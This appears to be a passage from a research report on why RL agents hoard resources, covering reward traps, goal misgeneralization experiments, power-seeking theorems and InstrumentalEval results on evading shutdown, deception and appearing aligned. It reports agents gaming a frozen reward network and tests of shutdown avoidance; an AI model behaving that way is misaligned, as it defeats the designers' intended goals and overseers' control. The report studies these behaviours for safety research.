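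*Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the same game, gave agents 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss, 1 for each resource harvested and 4 for each combat unit. Training runs with nearly the same total reward often differed drastically in how many games they won. One way of controlling the units earned much more reward than another, partly through better harvesting, but won about as often. Total reward was therefore a poor measure of success. The best agent still won 91% of its games against a pool of opponents that were mostly programs from past competitions.

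### How small a payment can trap an agent?

In all these games, the agent could also earn reward for winning or for growing stronger. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state environment, a reward of 5 points per step in the intermediate state made even a perfect learner abandon a goal worth 100 points, and a much smaller reward can have the same effect.

Let the goal's reward M be 20 and the chance ε of leaving the common state be 0.01 per step. An agent that always moves on needs 102 steps per round trip on average: 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. It loses 1 point in the intermediate state and gains 20 at the goal, so it earns 19 points per trip, or 0.186 per step, and no policy earns more.

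If the designer replaces the −1 with a payment of p, moving on appears to earn (p + 20)/102 per step, while staying earns p. Staying therefore appears better when p is above 20/101, or about 0.198. At p = 0.19, the agent still earns the best possible true average of 0.186. At p = 0.20, which is 1% of the goal's reward, it stays in the intermediate state forever and its true average is −1, the worst possible.

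The general threshold, εM/(1 + ε), depends on both how often the agent can reach the goal and how much the goal is worth. M is 20 throughout the table.

| Chance per step of leaving the common state | Steps per round trip | Best true average | Payment above which staying is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 102 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.75 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.33 | 10 |

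If the agent can return to the goal every third step, the payment does no harm until it reaches half the goal's reward.

### Mixing up reward and value

Marklund and colleagues are interested in payments that arise from a particular mistake: treating the *value* of a state, which includes the reward it leads to, as if it were the reward of the state itself. Write r for the true reward and V for the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's average reward. A faulty reward r̂ *conflates* the two if

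c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some constants c > 0 and k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants are there because rescaling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change which policy has the highest average. β measures the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the designer has used value in place of reward.

With M = 20, ε = 0.01 and the common state's value set to zero, the intermediate state has a value of 18.63 and the goal 19.81. The intermediate state is nearly as valuable as the goal because it leads there in one step. Mixing in a little of this value turns the intermediate state's reward from −1 into a positive number. The faulty reward passes the threshold once β exceeds about 0.061, so a mixture with just over 6% value is enough to trap the agent.

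Theorem 1 generalises this result. If the degree of conflation never falls below some fixed positive amount, then for a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that is optimal under the faulty reward has a true average of −1. The proof uses an ε below a third of that amount and an M above 9 divided by the square of that amount. These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. For a β of 0.061, they require an M of over 2,400, although an M of 20 is already large enough in this example.

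Theorem 2 describes how the mistake can arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices. Someone compares two moves from the same starting state and tends to prefer the one that leads to the more valuable state. The program assumes that the choice depends only on immediate reward. Since both moves start in the same state, that state's reward cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the difference in value between the next states. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation of reward and value.

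Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state environment. An agent that is optimal under the learned reward earns the lowest possible average true reward whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01, so almost any goal worth reaching is affected.

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for this environment and acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real cases exactly. They expect similar failures wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in a valuable but unrewarding state. A simulated business may fit this description if large sales are rare and a full warehouse is easy to maintain, but the theorem's mechanism applies only if the agent receives credit for the warehouse every day.

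### The top of the ladder

Marklund and colleagues' real example is an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* that stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching a key. It comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained a neural network to predict reward from comparisons between clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long. To test the network, they froze a version from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three of the nine games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new agent did much worse than the original, finding ways to raise the predicted reward while its real score fell.

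Ibarz and colleagues blame this behaviour on badly timed rewards. A network trained on the total reward of a clip can get the total roughly right while placing the points a moment too early. If some of the reward for the key falls on the top rung, the agent can collect it there repeatedly without taking the key. The cause in Theorem 2 may not apply, because in most of these experiments a program compared the clips using the game's own score, so no human judge was giving credit for progress towards the key.

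Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent, so one game ran straight into the next. Finishing a game therefore sent the agent back to the start, as reaching the goal does in the three-state environment. But the program that compared clips also treated the end of a game as a penalty, which gave the agent a separate reason not to finish and makes the two cases harder to compare.

Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent kept exploiting the reward network only when the network was frozen. If feedback continued during training, the agent's new exploits appeared in the clips and received low ratings. The price of leftover stock in a simulated business normally stays fixed throughout training, like the frozen network, so nothing corrects the price when an agent starts to exploit it.

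### One payment or many

In the three-state environment, the agent is trapped because it can collect the payment at every step. Suppose the designer instead keeps the true reward of −1 in the intermediate state and adds a one-time bonus B if the agent is there when the episode ends. An agent in this state with n steps left, where n is at least 2, can wait and receive B − n points. If it moves on, it earns at least 19 points, since it can then stay in the common state without penalty. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile only if n is less than B − 19. A bonus of 100, five times the goal's reward, keeps the agent waiting for at most the last 80 steps, however long the episode is.

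A similar limit holds in any environment. Let J be the expected true return of a policy and b its expected bonus, which lies between 0 and B. Write π* for the policy with the highest J, and π̂ for the one with the highest J + b. Then

J(π̂) + b(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + b(π*)

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ b(π̂) − b(π*) ≤ B

The agent never gives up more true reward than it gains in bonus. For leftovers, the largest possible bonus is the credit per unit times the most units the agent can hold. A shop with room for 100 units, credited at 5.1 points each, can therefore lose at most 510 points of true reward because of this credit, however long it runs. If the shop receives the credit every day instead, the limit is 510 points per day, so the total limit grows with the length of the episode.

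The limit is less reassuring when assets grow, as in the eight-unit example. With 20 decisions instead of three, an agent that keeps everything ends with about 26,600 units, while the best plan for the task spends everything at the last decision and earns about 17,700 points. At L = 1 the agent still prefers to keep everything, so it earns none of those points. The largest possible bonus grows as fast as the task reward when episodes get longer, and the agent loses all of the task reward no matter how long the episode is.

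Steady income falls between these cases. The StarCraft score depends only on what a player has at the end, but each further minute of mining adds to it. If mining brings in 1,000 points a minute, an agent that wins ten minutes before the time limit gives up 10,000 points, just as it would if it were rewarded for each minute of mining. The time limit and the minerals on the map limit the total, but it can still be far larger than any reward for winning.

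### Repeated payments that did not trap the agent

Repeated rewards do not always have this effect. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the battle game Dota 2. Each agent earned 0.006 points for every unit of gold it gained and kept the points after spending the gold. Winning earned 5 points, so before any adjustments, gaining 833 gold earned as many points as a win. OpenAI Five still beat the world champions in both games of their 2019 match.

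Two adjustments limited the reward agents could get by gathering gold indefinitely. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each agent's own, so if both teams gathered gold at the same rate, neither gained anything from it. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes. If an agent's income stayed constant, its total reward for gold over an endless game would equal only about 20 minutes' worth at the starting rate. If its income grew by more than two-thirds every ten minutes, its rewards for gold would still increase over time. OpenAI introduced the factor for another reason. Players become much more powerful as the game goes on, so without it, learning would have focused on the late stages.

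Agents could learn to play without rewards for holding useful assets, but those rewards made learning much faster. In a smaller experiment, agents trained only on wins and losses reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions.

OpenAI Five is weaker evidence about hoarding. The reward gave agents no reason to save gold, because they kept their points after spending it and earned a few more for some purchases. A script also decided which items to buy, so the agents had little opportunity to show whether they would have spent the gold well themselves.

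## Can an agent hoard when leftovers are worth nothing?

The StarCraft and μRTS agents gathered resources because gathering earned them reward. Without such a reward, and with L set to 0, the episode gives an agent no reason to keep a unit of a resource past its last use, but earlier training can. An agent that learned to gather a resource while it was scarce may keep gathering it when there is more than the agent can use.

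### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its reward specified. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first demonstrations. In one, the agent played CoinRun, a platform game that awards 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and going right had earned the same points in every training level.

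The agents in the previous section behaved in unintended ways because their rewards were faulty, but they scored well on those rewards. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly even on the reward it was trained on once the situation changes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general version of the argument. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. If a training method guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves as well as possible in training, it may produce an agent that pursues the second goal. This proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is likely.

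### Keys and chests

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and opening a chest uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward, so a key left at the end is worth nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In a training maze, the agent can use every key it finds. In a test maze with, say, ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are useless, or one for every chest. Langosco and colleagues report that the trained agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, but they give no average count.

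The detours earned nothing and delayed the remaining reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a 50-step detour lowers the value of a chest by about 5%. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent lost more reward by spending the rest of the episode trying to reach those keys, leaving chests unopened.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as it could and to visit chests occasionally. This works well where chests are plentiful, because an agent with a key soon comes across one. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because collecting keys was correlated with opening chests in training and gave more frequent feedback.

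Keys earn no reward, but the learning algorithm keeps an estimate of later reward, like the algorithms that bootstrap at a time limit. Picking up a key should raise this estimate, because nearly every key in training can open a chest. The algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than it had estimated, so the agent can learn to fetch keys before it has opened anything with them. An estimate of one chest per key is about right for every key in a training maze and for the first five in the test maze, but the sixth is worth nothing. The same error occurs when a fixed salvage price values the hundredth leftover unit like the first, although here no designer set the value of a key. This account is plausible, but Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's estimates only in CoinRun.

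### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect that depended only on the length of the training episodes. The agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent can carry up to ten shields, which earn no points themselves. The best plan is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

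Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The paper shows these results as curves averaged over the episodes and doesn't state totals.

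Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well in a short episode as one that prefers them only while monsters remain. After that, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters. Agents trained on short episodes had rarely seen a grid without monsters, and they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced this situation and learned to switch to apples.

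Even the agents trained for longer picked up some shields after the monsters had gone, but only about as often as an agent moving at random. A few surplus shields are therefore not a sign of hoarding unless an agent collects them more often than that. The agents trained for a short time also adjusted somewhat, and Shah and colleagues place these agents' behaviour between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields.

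Episode length therefore matters even when the terminal value is always zero, because in a longer episode the agent meets situations that arise only late. If a simulated business spends its first 30 days growing, an agent trained on 30-day episodes may never learn what to do when demand levels off.

Misgeneralization can also lead to the opposite of hoarding, where an agent uses up a resource it should have kept. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. Early in training, the agent was so slow that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned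 to leave some trees standing.

### Mazes that tell the two goals apart

If agents hoard because hoarding never lowered their reward in training, the remedy is to train them in situations where it does. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out how many such situations an agent needs and how to find them. They compare a true goal, such as opening chests, with a *proxy goal*, such as opening chests and collecting keys. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training there cannot discourage an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. In a *distinguishing* level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the true goal.

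Including a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to keep training from producing an agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and such an agent loses 0.5 on each of them. Its average loss in training is only 0.005. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this agent. In an environment made up entirely of such levels, the agent would lose 0.5 on average.

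The proposed alternative is to minimise the agent's largest *regret*, the gap between its return on a level and the best possible return there. An adversary, a second program, picks the training levels where the agent's regret is highest. Against the agent in the example, it would pick only distinguishing levels, so the average loss would be 0.5 instead of 0.005 and training could not stop with that agent. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. An agent whose largest regret is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 on any mix of the available levels.

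Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on their own version of Keys and Chests. Most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests are roughly non-distinguishing, and most with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing. An episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the keys allow, or after 128 steps. Leftover keys are worth nothing. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, agents pursued keys too much unless about 10% of the mazes had plenty of keys. In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made a large difference.

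The most advanced adversary kept a store of 4,096 high-regret mazes and made small random changes to them, such as adding a wall or moving a key. To measure regret exactly, a program calculated the best possible return for each maze by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. With this setup, the method was robust at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

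Exact regret is rarely available outside small games, so it was estimated as the best return from any earlier attempt at the maze minus the current agent's average. With this estimate, training with the same adversary did worse on Keys and Chests than ordinary training. In a maze with only three chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. If every attempt so far has wasted time on keys, even the best return is low, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary passes over the mazes that would correct the agent.

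To check that low scores came from pursuing keys, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the average number of keys agents carried in the 10-key mazes. Agents that scored worse generally carried more. Since there are only three chests, carrying more than three keys suggests that an agent gives keys too much priority. But the average would also rise if an agent picked up keys along its way and had trouble finding the few chests, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the agent seeks keys.

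This kind of training works only if the reward is correct in the distinguishing mazes. If leftover keys had earned enough credit at the end of the episode, the agent would have learned from the mazes with many keys to collect more of them. An agent can still hoard when leftovers are worth nothing, but training in mazes with many keys can then correct it.

### Related experiments in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Keys and Chests with language model agents. Two studies from 2026 examine how training carries over to new situations, but neither gives the agent anything to stockpile.

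Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately produced the failure in a small language model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model then almost always acted as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from their labels.

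Reinforcement learning had selected the behaviour that scored well in training, including its effects in situations outside training. The same might happen to a language model that already contained both a thrifty and an acquisitive way of running a shop, if it were trained only during shortages. This is speculation, and Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may not resemble failures that arise naturally.

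Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents were then trained on a second target. In tests, each agent entered mazes containing two objects, some in colours and shapes it had never seen. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in the reward required this. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. If the same holds for resources, an agent that learns to gather keys during a shortage may keep some of that preference after later training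 where keys are plentiful.

### Habit or valued end?

If hoarding means holding more of a resource than any rewarded use requires, an agent that gathers every key in a maze with few chests is hoarding. It may do so without valuing keys, out of a habit that training never discouraged, such as heading for any key in view. The term "goal misgeneralization" can still apply, because Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour and explicitly do not require that an agent represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

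Agents form such habits easily. In an experiment in *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023), an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must go to the goal of that colour at the other end. A trained agent can take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. It can then choose the goal from its position alone, without remembering the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents' performance dropped. The agent's own routine created the misleading pattern here, whereas Langosco and colleagues had planted theirs in the training levels. A shop agent that always keeps its stock low could similarly handle a full warehouse badly, because it would have almost no experience of one.

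A habit can also leave an agent with too few resources. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so it can learn to judge from its position whether it has the key. If it starts a test beside the door, it tries to go through without the key. Similarly, in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, agents trained only in mazes with plenty of keys did poorly where keys were scarce.

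Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent in the original Keys and Chests experiment occasionally chased the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it already had. This also supports the habit explanation, because an agent that valued having keys would gain nothing by chasing them, while an agent that responds to the sight of a key would chase them anyway. But the behaviour was only occasional, and the agent may have valued keys and mistaken the display for more of them.

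Results from CoinRun make it harder to attribute a single goal to such an agent. The algorithm trains two linked parts, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent stood at the wall that marks the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going every time, moving away from the position with the highest estimate. The estimates of a Keys and Chests agent might likewise be a poor guide to the goal behind its actions.

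However, the key collectors found their way through unfamiliar mazes, which takes more than repeating a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test for cases like this, which compares how probable a path is for an agent that seeks some goal and for a simple device that follows a fixed rule. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-seeker. But the researchers generated the paths themselves, and the device's rules could respond only to the square directly in front of it, which excluded habits such as "go to the nearest visible key". The consistent preferences that Brown and Young found are similarly ambiguous, because an agent that responded more strongly to some objects than to others would also make consistent choices.

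The experiments show that agents can collect a surplus when leftovers are worth nothing, and that the mix of situations in training affects how much they collect. They give little evidence of how often this happens by accident, since Langosco and colleagues built their mazes to produce it and Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples for the same purpose. They also cannot show whether the agents would have stopped by themselves, because the tests took place after training had finished, when the agents could no longer learn that the extra keys were useless. When training did include enough mazes with spare keys, agents learned to put the chests first. That result would be expected whether they had started out collecting keys from habit or from a preference for them.

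## Why does crediting leftovers confound a test of instrumental incentives?

To show an instrumental incentive, an experimenter has to find an agent that gathers resources because they help it do something else, in a setting where nothing rewards having them. When an environment credits leftovers, the agent may have gathered everything it holds at the end for that reward. Reward can't explain the key collectors' surplus, because the keys they had left at the end earned them nothing.

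People easily overlook this condition. In *Instrumental Convergence Bounty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guesses that two StarCraft agents rewarded for gathering resources would end up fighting for control of the map. Someone objects that this isn't what instrumental convergence means. Gathering wouldn't be evidence of instrumental convergence, because the agents are rewarded for it. Fighting over the map would be better evidence, since territory earns no reward and is useful only for the resources on it.

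### Three agents with 27 units

Set L to 1 in the eight-unit example and consider three agents:

- The *scorer* wants as many points as possible, whether they come from the task or from leftovers.
- The *planner* wants only task points, but expects a fourth decision at which it can spend whatever it has kept.
- The *miser* knows that the episode ends after three decisions. It wants task points but also likes having units, and a unit in hand is worth as much to it as a task point.

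All three keep every unit and finish with 27, although only the planner gathers units in order to do more of the task.

The argument does not depend on this example. Suppose the designer sets the terminal function S to the true continuation value, so that the best policy matches what an agent in the longer world would do over the same steps. Now take an agent whose world really does end at the cut-off, but which likes having its final holdings x exactly as much as S(x). Without discounting, both agents maximise

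r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + S(x)

The two agents therefore have the same best actions in every state, whatever the stock, price or number of days left. An experimenter will see no difference between them, even after running a million episodes or starting from unusual positions. Their mistakes won't distinguish them either if each agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones, because every mistake loses both agents the same amount of reward.

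An inaccurate credit can make some of the agents behave differently from the others. If L is 0.5, the scorer spends its units at the third decision, while the planner and the miser ignore the credit and keep theirs. A more accurate terminal value makes the environment a better model of a continuing business, but it also makes the agents' motives harder to infer from their behavior.

### What happens without the credit

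Setting L to 0 removes the payment for leftovers. An agent that still finishes with 27 units may like having them, or it may not have understood that the episode was about to end. If it instead spends everything at the third decision, the experimenter learns little, because an agent that gathers resources only as a means has no reason to keep any after their last use. We would expect it to spend them even if its instrumental incentive were very strong.

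A weak liking for units would also go unnoticed. If having a unit is worth h task points to the agent, keeping one at the third decision yields 1.5h and spending it yields 1. An agent with h = 0.6 therefore spends everything, just like an agent with h = 0. The first two decisions do not distinguish these agents either, because both keep their units there.

In Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench, which give unsold stock no credit, an agent's final stock also does not show how much the agent would have gathered if the business had continued.

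### How much can behaviour reveal about reward?

*Reward learning* is the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data of different kinds can reveal about a reward function in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Usually many reward functions fit the data equally well, so the reward is only *partially identifiable*.

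Perfect behaviour leaves a lot of room. Suppose an observer knows all the best actions in every state. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function R fits this knowledge exactly when there is some function Ψ of the state for which

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action a, with equality for the best actions and no others. Ψ acts as a value function. The observer can start from many different choices of Ψ and fill in rewards so that the best actions reach it and all other actions fall short. In the eight-unit example, an agent that keeps everything at the third decision reveals only that a leftover unit is worth more than 2/3 of a point to it. A worth of 0.7 fits as well as a worth of 100.

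An observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes. Such agents are commonly modeled as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that their odds of choosing one action over another depend on how much better that action is. If such an agent has a single unit at the third decision, and each point of advantage multiplies the odds by about 7.4, it keeps the unit 73% of the time when leftovers are worth 1 and 52% when they are worth 0.7. An observer who knows the multiplier can therefore tell the two leftover values apart.

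Some ambiguity remains even then. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour cannot reveal potential-based shaping. If an agent's rewards for gaining stock and penalties for losing it follow the shaping formula, and the final potential is zero, the agent behaves exactly as it would without them. Behaviour also cannot reveal how reward is divided among an action's possible random outcomes, as long as the average stays the same.

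Even if an observer knew that a final unit was worth exactly 1 point to each of the three agents with 27 units, the observer could not tell the agents apart. For the planner, the point is an estimate of the unit's later use. For the miser, it reflects a liking for the unit, and for the scorer, it is awarded for finishing with the unit. No further data from the same environment will show which of these reasons applies to which agent.

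The explanation matters once circumstances change. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, a helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and is thinking of her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Similarly, the planner would stop keeping units if it learned that there was no fourth decision, but the miser would not.

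Skalse and colleagues show that predictions can fail badly in a new environment. If the reward for an action can depend on the state that follows, a reward function can fit all the behaviour in one environment and still imply any preferences at all where a second environment works differently. They suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. All of these results assume unlimited data and an agent that follows the assumed model, so we would learn less from real observations.

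### Why do old people keep their money?

Economists have argued for decades over a human version of this problem. In Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg's life-cycle model, people save while they work and spend their savings in retirement. In the simplest version, they know how long they will live and don't want to leave an inheritance, so they die with nothing, like an agent whose leftovers are worth zero.

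Real retirees spend their wealth much more slowly. *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?* (French, Jones and McGee, 2023) followed Americans who were in their early to mid-seventies in 1996. Single people in the top third by income had median wealth of about $200,000 at the start, and as a group they still held substantial wealth well into their nineties.

Retirees who die with wealth may have wanted to leave it to their heirs, in which case it had a value at death, much like a credit for leftovers. Or they may have feared a long life with expensive care, in which case the wealth had a continuation value. That fear is reasonable, because average medical spending for single people in the middle third by income rises from about $6,000 a year at age 76 to $26,000 at age 100, including what the public programme Medicaid pays. Costs are also very uneven, and 5% of retirees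 account for 49% of all retirees' out-of-pocket spending in a given year. A cautious person who stays healthy and dies early leaves an estate without meaning to.

We can't tell the motives apart by the size of someone's savings, because the same dollar can serve both. Economists therefore look for something that affects only one of them. Hurd (1987), in *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests*, compared parents with childless people, since parents should hold on to more of their wealth if people save for their heirs. Hurd found no support for a bequest motive. The older people in the data also ran down their wealth over ten years, whereas most comparisons of different age groups at a single date had suggested that wealth keeps growing. Such comparisons can mislead because richer people live longer, so older groups contain a larger share of rich people.

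The comparison works only if parents and the childless are alike in every other way that affects saving, and they may not be. People without children have nobody to look after them at home and may face larger nursing bills, which gives them more reason to save for their own care. If parents save for heirs and the childless save for nursing homes, the two groups can end up with similar wealth even though both motives are strong.

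Kopczuk and Lupton responded to Hurd's work by letting the desire to leave a bequest vary from person to person. They estimated how many older people have this desire and how strong it is, after accounting for differences in lifetime resources. This avoids treating all parents alike, but the estimates depend on a model of how people without the desire would save, so some of the ambiguity remains in the model's assumptions.

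Researchers still disagree about the relative size of the bequest and precautionary motives. French and colleagues consider both important and add a third, since many retirees want to stay in their homes and find it hard to spend housing wealth while living there. They cite an estimate that saving for medical costs in old age accounts for 13.5% of all wealth in the United States. Advisor Perspectives' *The Elderly Keep Accumulating Assets* (2023) reports research that attributes much of retirees' slow spending to bequest motives and finds only limited evidence for precautionary saving.

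The dispute over why retirees save matters for policy. Few retirees buy insurance for long-term care. If they save out of caution, this may indicate that the insurance market is failing and that government action could help, according to French and colleagues. If they save mainly for heirs or to keep their homes, such insurance may be worth little to them. An economist cannot observe how the same retirees would save in a world without medical bills. A designer can run a similar test on a simulated agent, but only by changing the environment.

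### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Perhaps nobody needs to identify an agent's motive if nearly every goal would lead it to gather resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this general kind, although they concern options rather than resources.

For example, suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a junction with a choice between two others. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. In four of them, the 3 is on the right, so going right is best. An observer who knows nothing about which state the agent prefers should therefore expect it to go right.

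Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the best return the agent can get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The measure leaves out the reward for the state itself and rescales for the discount factor. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a single final state has a power of 1/2 and a choice between two has a power of 2/3.

The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment, where the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other. A related result covers shutdown for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run. The agent can't leave the shutdown state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

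An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be the best one. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is best only a third of the time.

The step from keeping options open to accumulating resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues say they are extrapolating when they suggest that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources if the discount factor is close to 1. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this step and that it does not follow from the theorems. An agent can value keeping its options open without being willing to give up everything else to do so.

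Thorstad also doubts that counting options predicts much. If the single shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case the number of states was a poor guide. The same doubt applies to a simulated warehouse. If the program records which shelf each unit is on, a full warehouse has far more possible states than an empty one, but moving boxes between shelves doesn't make the stock more useful.

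An agent whose highest reward is for shutdown will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would make it do something else. Turner and colleagues' theorem is useful when an observer doesn't know the reward function and has no reason to favour one arrangement over another. In a simulated business, the designer chose the reward function. If that function credits leftovers, the agent has a specific reason to hold them, and what other reward functions would favour is irrelevant. If it doesn't, all final stocks earn the same reward, and on the last day the agent has no later choices to keep options open for.

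Tarsney defends a more general version of the claim about power, which doesn't assume that the agent's reward is a sum collected step by step. But Tarsney expects it to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and an agent running a vending machine is far from having such a chance.

### Probes without an economy

Some current tests give no credit for leftovers because they contain no resources to hold. InstrumentalEval, for example, gives a model 76 written prompts in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model answers in text, and a second language model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour being tested.

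In UK Government BEIS's *InstrumentalEval*, a public implementation of the test, GPT-4o judged 54% of its own answers to be instrumental, ranging from none of those about deception to 95% of those about evading shutdown. The results are sensitive to details of the set-up. The same model's rate for appearing aligned was 36% in this implementation and 64% with the original code.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the test to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, through its training. Its developers released versions from many stages. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. If reinforcement learning encourages instrumental goals, the rate should rise in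 the final stage.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate ended well below where it started. Between the first and last rows, 13 answers stopped counting as instrumental and 3 began to. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The earlier rise is less certain. Most of it happened before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 is only six answers above the level at the start of that stage. The judges also disagreed most at the peak, where a second judge gave the same verdict on 55% of answers, compared with 88% for the final model.

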